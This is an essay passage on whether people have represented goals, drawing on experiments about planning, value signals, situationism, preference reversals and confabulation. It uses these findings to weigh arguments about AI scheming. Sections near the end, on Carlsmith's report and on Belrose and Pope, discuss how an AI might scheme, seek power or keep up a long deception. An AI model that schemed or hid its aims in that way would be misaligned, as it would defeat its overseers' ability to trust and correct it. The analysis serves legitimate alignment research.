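The planner now prefers the second character, although she has just won after picking the first. Researchers call the planner's method model-based, because it uses an internal model of what leads to what, and the habit-learner's method model-free. The two methods make different predictions whenever the previous trial took the rare route:

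| Previous trial | Habit-learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, win | repeat the character | repeat the character |
| Rare route, win | repeat the character | switch |
| Usual route, no win | switch | switch |
| Rare route, no win | switch | repeat the character |

Seventeen people each played 201 trials, and their choices matched a mixture of the two columns. They were more likely to choose the same character again after a win, as a habit-learner would be, but the effect of a win also depended on the route, as it would for a planner. Both patterns were highly significant across the group. Individual estimates showed the first pattern in 14 people and the second in 10.

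Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula in which a character's value is a weighted average of the planner's value and the habit-learner's. The median weight was 39 per cent for the planner and 61 per cent for the habit-learner. In the example, those weights give the first character a value of about 0.57 and the second about 0.53. A typical player would still lean toward the first character, but less strongly than a pure habit-learner would.

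The 39 per cent is not a general measure of how much people plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original game offered little reward for planning, so a sensible player might not plan. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reported a mean planner weight of 63 per cent in a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder. It also linked performance on the task to whether participants' drinking intentions carried over into daily life.

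The pattern of choices alone cannot rule out that a player memorised the last column of the table as four separate rules and never thought about where a character leads. But learning those rules should not help a player in a test involving pudding and soup. Friedel and colleagues gave both tests to the same men and had usable results from 13 of them. Those who showed more of the planner's pattern in the game also tended to turn away more from the devalued food (a correlation of 0.71). The sample is small and a correlation doesn't identify the cause, but we would expect this result if both tests depend on the ability to use expected outcomes.

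### How far ahead people plan

The two-step game is too short to show how far ahead people can plan. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a larger relative of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows by nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so nobody can memorise good replies to all of them.

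The researchers wrote a program that plays roughly as people do. It scores each position quickly by counting features such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square empty. It then searches ahead through a few promising moves, the opponent's best replies and its own next moves, dropping lines that score badly. It sometimes misses a feature, as people do. When fitted to one person's games, it predicted about 41 per cent of that person's other moves exactly, well above chance. The squares it considered also partly matched where players looked, and the size of its search helped predict how long they took. Versions of the program without the search predicted people's moves less well.

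This is evidence that people look ahead, but the program also relies on heuristics. It scores each imagined position by counting features, and its search uses those scores to compare possible futures. A single decision can therefore use both heuristics and represented goals, so finding one does not rule out the other.

In one experiment, 30 people played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, counting both players' moves in the best line they considered. They also overlooked fewer features. Their playing strength rose by an average of 90 points, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Players were getting faster, so the extra depth did not come from taking longer over each move. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had each played at least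 100 games.

The fitted depth was between four and six moves, more than players tended to report. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against reading this as six equally definite steps, because the program plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones loosely, and it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. The increase in depth with practice is better evidence than the exact depth.

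People also adjust how far ahead they plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, a 2025 study, gave people problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead to collect gems. At each required depth, people's first plans best matched those of a program that looked just far enough ahead to solve the problem. But *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) found that quick, shallow simulation describes people's reasoning about unfamiliar games better than the five-move search of a practised player.

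### Value signals in the brain

If represented goals are internal states, some brain signals should track an outcome's current value and affect choices. Much of the search for these signals has focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In the scans by Valentin and colleagues, activity in this region changed markedly depending on whether people chose an action for the devalued food or for another food.

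Recordings from monkeys show the same effect in single cells. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes a neuron that responded to the taste of glucose when the monkey wanted it. As the monkey drank its fill and wanted glucose less, the neuron's response to the same taste fell to zero, but its response to blackcurrant juice hardly fell.

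In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings of brain cells in monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. Suppose a monkey is equally happy with one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice. A cell that tracks value should respond equally to both offers, even though they differ in taste and amount. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of cells found in such experiments. One group tracks the value of a particular juice on offer, another tracks which juice the monkey chooses, and the third tracks the value of the chosen offer.

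Such a cell might instead be tracking sweetness or some other ingredient that the monkey happens to like. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) acknowledged the strongest evidence against this in a *Correction* to one of their papers. The more two juices differed in their relative value to the monkey, the more the cells' responses to them differed. Anyone who thinks the cells track ingredients would have to explain why their response to those ingredients varied with the monkey's preferences.

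A signal can track value without affecting choice, so researchers have also interfered with the region. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to switch off the corresponding area in mice. The mice chose less consistently, and the relative value they placed on two juices shifted erratically. In people, magnetic pulses applied through the scalp can disturb the network that includes the orbitofrontal cortex. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes an experiment in which pictures predicted sweet or savoury food odours. After the pulses, volunteers kept choosing pictures that predicted an odour they no longer liked, whereas untreated volunteers switched. The treated volunteers still rated the odours normally, so they could report what each odour was worth to them but no longer used that knowledge to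 choose.

How the region affects choice is less clear. Some work with rats on a version of the two-step task suggests that the region's value signals guide learning directly and choice only indirectly. If that is right, an outcome representation can still influence later behaviour through learning.

The brain also does not seem to keep planning fully separate from habit. Eryilmaz, Rodriguez-Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Neural determinants of human goal-directed vs. habitual action control*, scanned 72 people and found different regions more active in goal-directed and habitual choices. But Daw and colleagues found that a signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, followed a mixture of the planner's and the habit-learner's predictions, when they had expected it to follow only the habit-learner's. The planner's predictions had a larger share in the signal of people who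 planned more in the game. The researchers took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate habit-learner.

### Patients who can state a goal but not carry it out

People with damage to the front of the brain can know a goal and still fail to act on it. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal injuries who did well on intelligence tests. The researchers sent them to a shopping street with a short list of errands and some simple rules. The patients understood the task, but they worked inefficiently, broke rules and left errands undone.

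These patients show why evidence like Carlsmith's calls for caution. Someone can sincerely state a goal even when the mental state behind the words has little control over what they do. A represented goal must, by definition, control behaviour, so a statement of intent is not enough to establish one. But the patients are also evidence against the view that goals are merely summaries of behaviour. They had the errand list in mind and did some of what was on it, yet an observer who summarised their behaviour on that street would not have produced the list.

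Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, used the four-in-a-row game to find out which part of planning fails after damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They tested ten patients with this damage, eight with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 30 healthy people of similar age. Each played 40 games against a computer that adjusted its difficulty. The frontal patients played worse than both other groups. According to the fitted program, the frontal patients looked fewer moves ahead and more often overlooked important features of the board. Everyone had played practice games and answered comprehension questions, so the frontal patients knew the aim of the game, but they were worse at working out how to achieve it.

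The same team also gave the two-step task to 49 patients, 30 of them with frontal damage of this kind, and to 20 healthy people. They found no differences in behaviour between the groups and little sign of planning in any of them. The task did not detect a difficulty that a richer game revealed, which is another reason not to treat it as a general measure of goal-directedness.

### Ends that no ancestor met

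Most of the outcomes in these experiments were foods, and inherited drives can easily explain why people value food. It is harder to see how such drives could explain why anyone wants to prove a theorem or keep a vow of celibacy.

Four-in-a-row is a small example, because no ancestor gained anything by getting four black pieces in a line. Players learn about this outcome from the rules and soon imagine several moves that might lead to it. Laboratory volunteers might want to please the experimenter or earn a fee, but the app users chose to play in their own time.

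Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review evidence that such quick adoption is normal. People can immediately value a new and otherwise neutral outcome if it fits their current goal, and then learn from it as they would from a reward. They also put a lot of effort into activities such as Sudoku puzzles and races, which do little for their immediate survival. Molinaro and Collins think evolution probably supplied the machinery that regulates rewards, but that the variety of things people find rewarding is hard to explain on evolutionary timescales.

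Explaining where an abstract goal comes from means explaining both how people get the idea of it and why they care about it. They get the idea almost entirely from language and teaching. Nobody can want to prove a conjecture about prime numbers without having learned what a prime number is, and a vow requires institutions that explain what one promises and to whom. Molinaro and Collins also describe "goal contagion", in which people adopt a goal, such as becoming a doctor, after seeing others pursue it.

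Inherited drives probably explain part of why people care about their goals. In mathematics, the obvious candidate is curiosity, which other animals share. Monkeys in early experiments spent long periods on complex puzzles without any reward. A mathematician may also want her colleagues' admiration. But neither drive can explain her particular choices unless we add what she is trying to prove, because curiosity alone doesn't determine which conjecture she works on or how she begins the proof.

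In principle, we could test a mathematician with a version of outcome devaluation. Suppose she has worked on proving a conjecture for two years, and a colleague emails her a counterexample. If she checks it and abandons her proof that afternoon, she has changed her behaviour because of what she now believes about the outcome, without having to learn from failed attempts. If the colleague sends a valid proof instead, her response would be evidence of why she cared, even if different motives could have produced the same two years of work. If she wanted the credit for being first, she will probably move on, but if she wanted to know why the conjecture is true, she will read the proof.

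Celibacy is a harder case, and in one way a weaker example. The sex drive cannot support a vow against sex, though a wish for approval or a fear of punishment might. A vow can also become a simple rule of avoidance, and a person with no interest in sex could keep it without planning. A monk who expects a friendship to test his vow and asks to move to another monastery is better evidence, because he is responding to something that has not happened. If he keeps the vow for the sake of a life after death, he is also acting for an outcome that has never rewarded him and that he can have learned of only through descriptions. Respect and companionship in the monastery may still have rewarded him for keeping the vow.

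Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, gives those present rewards a larger role. He argues that selection works too slowly to set people's goals directly, so within a lifetime goals must rest on patterns of reward, whose link with fitness is now "purely historic". He also argues that people's imaginations can supply reward. A good story, such as the belief that eating a certain food is morally wrong, can become a goal in its own right if it stands out from its rivals.

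On this account, culture supplies the story and an inherited reward process makes it compelling. That is compatible with represented goals, since nobody can enjoy imagining an outcome without representing it. But it also suggests that some professed ends persist because they are pleasant to believe in, whether or not they guide action. Ainslie mentions a buyer's belief that Matisse painted the picture he bought. That belief may please the buyer for years without changing anything he does. To count an abstract end as a represented goal, we need to see it change what people do, as it does for the monk who asks to move.

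Nobody has measured how much of people's motivation to pursue abstract goals comes from culture and how much from inherited drives. The experiments on new outcomes cannot separate the two, because every participant already has a full set of inherited drives. But the experiments do show that people can pursue outcomes their genes did not specify.

### Many goals and no sign of a slot

People easily adopt new goals, which could look like evidence for a goal slot. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which people in a scanner chose among the same objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. An experimenter changed the goal with a few words, and the volunteers used their knowledge of the objects differently. Both their choices and their brain activity tracked how useful each object was for the current goal.

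But the volunteers kept their other goals while they imagined lighting a fire, and they would presumably have left the scanner if the building had caught fire. Skills also do not transfer completely to a new goal. Four-in-a-row players understood the goal from the start but needed practice before they looked further ahead. And if the striatum combines the results of planning with those of past reward, a new goal would have to work alongside old learning rather than simply take control of it.

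The experiments also don't reveal one final goal that all the others serve. Eating tomato soup made people value tomato less but left chocolate attractive, as we would expect if people want many things. Premise 1 of the argument from human planning requires only that people have representations of outcomes that control some of their choices, not that they have a final goal or a slot. The experiments support this premise.

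## Testing the objection that human motivation is patchy

The experiments on devalued food and four-in-a-row tested each person in one setting on one task. In ordinary life people move between settings all day, and their aims seem to change. A man who is patient with his customers may shout at his children an hour later. According to the objection, if a goal inside him explained his conduct, he would pursue it in both places. Since he doesn't, triggers in each setting must explain what he does. On this view, people act on the "contextually-activated heuristics" that Belrose and Pope expect training to produce, which makes them a poor example of minds with goals.

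Philosophers call a close relative of this view situationism. Upton defines it as the claim that a person's situation, or what she takes it to be, predicts and explains her behaviour better than her traits do. Drawing on decades of experiments, Doris called behaviour "extraordinarily sensitive to variation in circumstance" in *Lack of Character* (2002).

Doris was writing about traits such as compassion, which differ from goals. We expect an honest person to behave honestly everywhere, but someone with a represented goal should change her behaviour whenever her situation changes what will achieve it, as the traveller did when her friend moved to Porto. So variation across situations in those experiments is not in itself evidence against goals. Behaviour is evidence against goals when people respond to something that makes no difference to any outcome they plausibly want, or ignore something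 that does.

### Children who cheat in one place and not in another

In 1924 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May took charge of a large study of children's character. American schools were then adopting programmes to instil virtues such as honesty, assuming that a child who learned honesty in the classroom would practise it elsewhere. May doubted this. In a 1928 paper, given while the study was still under way, he argued that schools have a much harder task if conduct always depends on the circumstances, because habits carry over only to situations that share elements with those where they were formed (quoted in Fairchild, 2006).

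Croom (2014) summarises the results in *Vindicating virtue*. Hartshorne and May gave 33 behavioural tests of honesty, self-control and altruism to 10,865 children from 23 communities, most of them between the fifth and eighth grades. The tests covered classrooms, homes, play and athletics. The average correlation between any two tests of the same quality was only about 0.20, where 1 would mean that one test predicted the other perfectly and 0 that it did not help at all. One test therefore accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in another (0.20 squared). Knowing that a boy copied answers in class is very little help in predicting whether he will cheat in a race.

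One act is a noisy measurement, however, much like one question in an exam. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, a standard formula gives the correlation R between a child's average on k tests and the same child's average on k others:

R = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation r between single tests is 0.20, the combined scores on two separate sets of ten tests correlate at 0.71. The psychologist Seymour Epstein showed the same effect in the late 1970s with people's daily records of their feelings and behaviour, where averages over many days agreed with each other far better than single days did. So a low correlation between single tests is compatible with lasting differences between children.

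Recent work on lying also finds effects of both stable differences between people and the situation. *Who lies?*, a large reanalysis of cheating experiments, reports that people differ strongly in their willingness to lie, and that people who score high on a personality scale for sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed cheat less. Markowitz (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat for gain in a situation that either encouraged or discouraged cheating. Both the situation and personality predicted who cheated, but personality mattered more in some situations than in others. Public data on 5,757 people from many laboratories supported these results.

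Stable averages do not prove that people have goals, because a lasting stock of heuristics would produce them too. People with goals could also produce the low correlations. A girl who copies answers to please her father but would never take a coin from a friend looks inconsistent only if we assume that both temptations test a single trait, honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reports a similar point by the philosopher Rachana Kamtekar, that behaviour that looks erratic to an observer may make sense given the person's own goals and plans.

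### A man in an alley

John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment on helping in 1973. They asked 47 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a talk, either on jobs for seminary students or on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning. The experimenters had told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, others that the assistant was ready for them, and others that they were already late.

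Croom reports that Darley and Batson left out seven students, mostly because the students had become suspicious. Of the remaining 40, 16 offered some help: 63 per cent of those with time to spare, 45 per cent of the middle group and 10 per cent of those who were late. These percentages imply groups of eight, 22 and ten students, so only one late student helped. The experiment is good evidence that hurry reduced helping, but it was too small to measure by how much.

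Lateness also matters because it gave the students another outcome to care about. People were waiting for them, so a student who wanted both to help and to be on time would have had to give something up. Defenders of character traits have made this kind of reply to several of the experiments. But one can always invent a competing motive afterwards, so the reply needs its own test. That test could use outcome devaluation, as the tomato soup experiment did, by having someone tell the late students just before the alley that the talk was off. If they then stopped as often as the unhurried students, the wish to be on time had kept them walking. If they still rushed past, hurrying had become a routine that no longer depended on its purpose.

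Finding a coin in a telephone booth is a better candidate for an irrelevant detail. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers but not for others. As each caller walked away, an accomplice dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this study had replication problems, though many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. If finding a coin can have even a fraction of the original effect, most people do not have a steady concern for strangers that determines whether they help. But someone who helps still has to see what the stranger needs and work toward it, so even if the coin affects which goal she takes up, it doesn't follow that she has no goals.

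The presence of other people can have a similar effect. In a 1969 experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with only 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued that fear of embarrassment explains such results, and that people don't realise how strongly it affects them. People who fear embarrassment are responding to an outcome they expect, so this explanation still attributes their behaviour to a motive, though a different one. Sabini and Silver nevertheless accepted that morally unimportant features of a situation can influence what people do.

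It is unclear how far these laboratory results apply to real emergencies. Philpot and colleagues examined 219 videos of aggressive behaviour in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, but most bystanders did not, with fewer than four of about 16 intervening on average.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In the version philosophers cite most, 65 per cent of participants continued to the maximum shock. When Milgram had two authorities give contradictory orders at 150 volts, participants stopped at that level or one step later. This suggests that many had wanted to stop and that pressure from a single authority had kept them going. That is hard to explain if they had no aims of their own.

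Piovarchy (2023), in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, argues that stress, ambiguity and unfamiliarity can temporarily prevent people from recognising and acting on moral reasons, and that someone who fails to show a trait under such conditions may still have it. Similarly, someone may have a goal that she fails to pursue under such conditions, but we have no reason to believe she has it unless it guides her choices in at least some others.

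Even the leading situationists accepted a good deal of stability within narrow limits. Doris and his fellow philosopher Gilbert Harman denied that most people are temperate in every setting, but they granted that many have "local" traits, such as moderation when eating at home. This view allows for goals that operate only in some settings.

### Preferences and intentions that give way

The evidence so far compares people in different circumstances. Preference reversals, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971, are more troubling because the facts stay the same and only the question changes. Suppose one bet gives a 90 per cent chance of winning £10 and another gives a 10 per cent chance of winning £90. Each pays £9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet, but many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier one when asked for the lowest price at which they would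 sell each bet.

Someone who chooses the safe bet over the long shot, then prices the safe bet at £8 and the long shot at £15, has reversed her ranking. If she acted on all these preferences, a trader could exploit her. She would swap a long shot for the safe bet, sell the safe bet for £8, and pay £15 to get the long shot back, leaving her with what she started with and £7 poorer.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that the reversals occur because people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas the odds weigh more heavily when people choose. They later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect came from flaws in the experiments, but they found it again.

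Preference reversals are strong evidence that people don't consult a fixed internal ranking of outcomes. They do not suggest that people lack goals altogether. A woman who reverses her preference between two bets wants money in both cases and knows that either bet might win her some. She seems to lack a settled rate for trading a better chance against a bigger prize, so she works one out when someone asks, and the question affects the result.

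Intentions also control behaviour only in part. People who intend to exercise are more likely to do so, but that might be because people who already exercise also say they intend to. To test whether intentions change behaviour, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran in 2006 pooled experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured what they did. Behaviour changed too, but less than intentions had, especially when people had little control over the behaviour or conditions favoured habit.

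These experiments count against both extremes. Changing people's intentions changed their behaviour, which should not have happened if heuristics had already settled the behaviour and intentions only described it. But the change was smaller than it should have been if intentions fully controlled behaviour. A programme that changes an intention may also teach a skill or provide a reminder, however, and either could affect behaviour directly.

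Habits have proved surprisingly hard to create in the laboratory, although the intention gap might suggest that habit takes over whenever people have repeated an action often enough. In five experiments published in 2018, Sanne de Wit and her colleagues tried to show that longer training makes people carry on with an action after its outcome has lost its value, as it can in rats, but all five failed. The results show that repeating an action does not quickly make people stop caring about its outcome, but not that people lack habits, because a few sessions in a laboratory are a poor substitute for ten years of driving the same route.

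### A tangle that can still plan

If people plan flexibly in some situations and follow triggers in others, we need a way to describe minds that do both. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his report on scheming, Carlsmith places minds on a spectrum. It runs from rigid systems, like the digger wasp in the story, to systems that keep adjusting their actions to promote their goals however much their circumstances change. He suspects humans are somewhere in the middle.

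Carlsmith's evidence for flexibility is how people respond to new instructions. If you describe an arbitrary task to someone, they can usually reason about how to do it, and often do it decently on their first try. He concludes that people have some kind of "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", and he expects AIs that match people across diverse tasks to have one too.

He also describes how people act on impulse, intuition and rules of thumb. You may not want a cookie until you walk past the jar and notice yourself reaching in. A therapist relies on intuition, and someone who believes that honesty is the best policy doesn't calculate the effects of each honest remark. A bond trader who has learned the right rules of thumb will often beat a colleague who reasons through every trade, though the same rules might fail her if she switched to cryptocurrencies. Flexible reasoning helps most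 when circumstances vary widely. Heuristics often work better when circumstances are familiar and time is short, so even very capable minds with limited resources may keep many of them.

Carlsmith admits that the distinction between clean and messy minds is not fully clear to him. A mind is messy if its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs, skills and subgoals. Finding simple local steps inside a mind does not prove that it is messy, because all computation consists of small steps that do not look goal-directed by themselves.

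Carlsmith illustrates this with two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a tender-hearted animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred cares about neither the animals nor the money, but he loves doing the tasks efficiently. Carlsmith expects Fred to do the job better, because Bob would push the animals into their cages less forcefully, and horror and disgust would distract him.

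If Bob had a goal slot, he could load "do this job well" into it and work exactly like Fred. He can't, because the compassion that made him want the money also affects what he notices and how hard he pushes. Yet Bob clearly has a represented goal. He took a job he hates because he expected it to produce wages, and the wages to help animals. He would probably resign if the charity closed down. Carlsmith's example is invented, so it isn't experimental evidence, but it is realistic enough to show that a distant goal can control someone's large decisions while older feelings interfere with the small ones. Carlsmith adds that many people perform well at work they don't care about, including spies inside governments they despise.

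### Learned influences and shard theory

Carlsmith describes the mixture but not how people acquire it. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, tries to explain this. It holds that human values are learned influences on decisions, or "shards", which particular contexts activate. Pope later wrote the argument against goal realism with Belrose, so his theory of human values is relevant to interpreting that argument.

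*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses a friendship to explain the process. Someone tells a joke, her friend smiles, and her brain's reward system responds. Her brain then assigns credit for the reward, strengthening the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell the joke. Many such events build an influence on her decisions that favours the friend's company in similar situations. Other rewards build other influences, and her behaviour at any moment depends on which ones her situation activates.

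This account fits the evidence of patchiness well. Someone might be generous with friends and mean in business because she learned the two patterns from different rewards, and no single concern for others ever governed both. But the account could explain almost any inconsistency after the fact, so its fit with the results of Hartshorne and May is weak support. A stronger test would be to use a person's history of rewards to predict which influences will be active in which situations.

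Shard theory leaves open whether the activated influences are heuristics or represented goals. A heuristic that formed around the friend might simply make her reach for the telephone when she feels lonely. But if she learns that he has moved to Porto and looks up trains, the influence is leading her to use what she knows about the world to reach an outcome. That outcome matters to her now because she is lonely, and she looks up trains because they could help her reach it. A goal can therefore meet the definition of a represented goal on lonely evenings even if it is active only then.

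### What an objective can do if it only filters

Even an active goal may explain little of what a person does if it works like the objective in Belrose and Pope's example of a hospital planner. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they describe a language model that proposes surgical plans and a classifier that picks the one least likely to bring a lawsuit. They say the objective is less like the system's true goal than like new evidence, which adjusts the probabilities the language model had already given to different plans.

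A small calculation shows what they mean. Suppose the language model proposes a routine operation 90 per cent of the time, an operation with extra checks 9.9 per cent of the time, and endless cleaning with no operation 0.1 per cent of the time. The classifier rates cleaning as safest and the routine operation as riskiest. The chance that the system ends up with each plan then depends on how many proposals it requests:

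| Proposals requested | Routine operation | Extra checks | Endless cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 37% | 63% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the plan most likely to win changes. If the language model never proposes a plan, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers, the system cannot choose it, however many requests are made. Belrose and Pope add that blackmail would not get the best score even if the model proposed it. The classifier has learned simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in past cases, so mentioning checking or cleaning would improve a plan's score more than a clever scheme would.

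They concede in a footnote that a real inner optimiser would probably not rely on a single round of random proposals, but maintain that it would still use scores from some internal classifier to favour some computations over others. They add that any further quirks in its method would only widen the gap between the inner objective and the whole system's behaviour.

Human intentions are partly like this. A woman who decides to eat healthily may choose the best of the five dinners that memory and habit offer her. If her new intention improves how she rates dinners but she still thinks of the same five, her diet can get no healthier than the best of them. This may be one reason why a change in people's intentions produces a smaller change in their behaviour.

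But besides filtering options, her intention can lead her to look for new ones. If none of the five will do, she can look for a recipe because she wants a healthier dinner. The planner never does this, since it requests the same kinds of plans whatever the scores are. The traveller to Lisbon likewise thought of buses because she still wanted to see her friend after the railway cancelled her train.

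People can also check a plan against its results. The hospital's classifier rates a description of a plan. If endless cleaning happens to score well, nothing in the system will detect that no patient has had an operation, whereas a hospital manager would notice within a day. Managers can also make the mistake of chasing targets that no longer serve patients, but they can compare a target with what they wanted it to achieve. So the planner example does not show that human intentions are as weak as the planner's objective.

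### Power and scheming without a single goal

The patchiness of human motivation is strong evidence that no single goal governs everything a person does, but weak evidence against people having many local goals that compete with one another, depend on context and share control with heuristics. Premise 1 of the argument from human planning requires only these local goals. The human case doesn't support the prediction that a trained network will pursue one fixed aim everywhere.

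A mind with messy goals may still be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that such a mind can seek power, as humans do. An ambitious politician may eat on impulse, take inconsistent attitudes to risk and neglect his friends, yet spend twenty years collecting allies and removing rivals. Power is useful for many ends, so he can seek it without deciding which end matters most to him.

Scheming may require motivation that is less patchy than a human's. Carlsmith considers a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless in short conversations, which could earn much of its reward through local heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention. A schemer could not rely on these alone, because its good behaviour has to depend on its calculations about power.

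Carlsmith uses AlphaStar, a program trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, as an extreme comparison. It adapts to many situations in ways that help it win, but it is brittle in others. To scheme, it would have to play well as part of a long-term plan to gain power outside the game, which requires far more goal-directedness than winning does. Carlsmith thinks that more advanced work, such as science or personal assistance, may also require far less goal-directedness than scheming, though more than StarCraft does.

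Messiness also affects how a schemer could arise and how well it would perform. If goals and skills are entangled, a tiny change to a network's weights probably can't replace one goal with another and leave every skill able to serve the new one. Training might also have to change many heuristics and patterns of attention. A schemer might resemble Bob on the factory farm, doing the trainers' tasks a little worse than a network whose final goal was to do those tasks. Training would then tend to favour the second network.

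Carlsmith offers the higher standard for scheming only as an intuition. His example of spies is a reason for caution about it, since spies have the same impulses and inconsistencies that psychologists have measured in other people, and some of them still keep up a deception for decades.

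## Testing the objection that goals are interpretations of behaviour

A person with many small, competing goals still has goals. A more radical objection is that people act for other reasons and then read goals into what they did. *The limits of introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that we make up goals and preferences as we go along, both for other people and for ourselves. Carlsmith's account of wanting to go to New York might then be a plausible story about a purchase whose real causes he never observed.

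Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without experiments. They argue that evolution cannot determine exactly what an animal is aiming at, so a precise goal can come only from whoever describes the animal. The two arguments need different answers because the psychologists' evidence is about what people know of themselves, while the philosophers' argument would also apply to animals such as frogs.

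### Reasons made up afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

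In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later the researchers asked them to name a detergent, among other things, to see whether that pair would bring Tide to mind. Across eight such tests, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

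Nisbett and Wilson proposed that such answers come from common theories about what usually causes what. They asked 152 students to read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had made the scene more moving. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same thing, so those who had read it were probably not drawing on private knowledge of their own minds.

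These studies don't show how often people are wrong about themselves in general, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit this, and add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the theory never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistics. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that the stocking study has misled readers because the causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper might be well aware of comparing four pairs without knowing what caused the choice.

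Stranger cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager they called P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. When asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said, without any sign of guessing, that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain had never seen the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that this half contains an "interpreter" that explains whatever the person does. Few such patients exist, however, and severe epilepsy had often affected their brains long before the surgery.

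Healthy people can do something similar. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent including suspicions they mentioned later. Many gave reasons, some of which cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

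Later work suggests that people know more about their choices than this result implies. Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but before asking some participants for their reasons, they helped them recall step by step how they had chosen. About 80 per cent of these participants detected the swap, compared with about a third of the others. This suggests that the original participants often failed to use information they had or could easily have kept. It does not prove that they had accurate knowledge all along, because the interview may have made people look harder at the photographs.

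### What a false reason leaves intact

The shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings were wrong about what had influenced them, but right that they were trying to find the best pair, as the interviewer had asked. All four pairs were identical, so something irrelevant to quality had to decide their choice.

A problem that Norman Maier set in 1931 shows the difference between the two kinds of knowledge more clearly. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone got stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions. Before giving some people this hint, Maier had twirled a weight on a cord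 in front of them, a clue he knew to be useless. All of them said that the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

These people did not know where their idea came from, but they all knew they wanted to tie the cords together. That goal also helps explain why the hint worked, since someone with no interest in the problem would be unlikely to look for a weight after seeing a cord swing.

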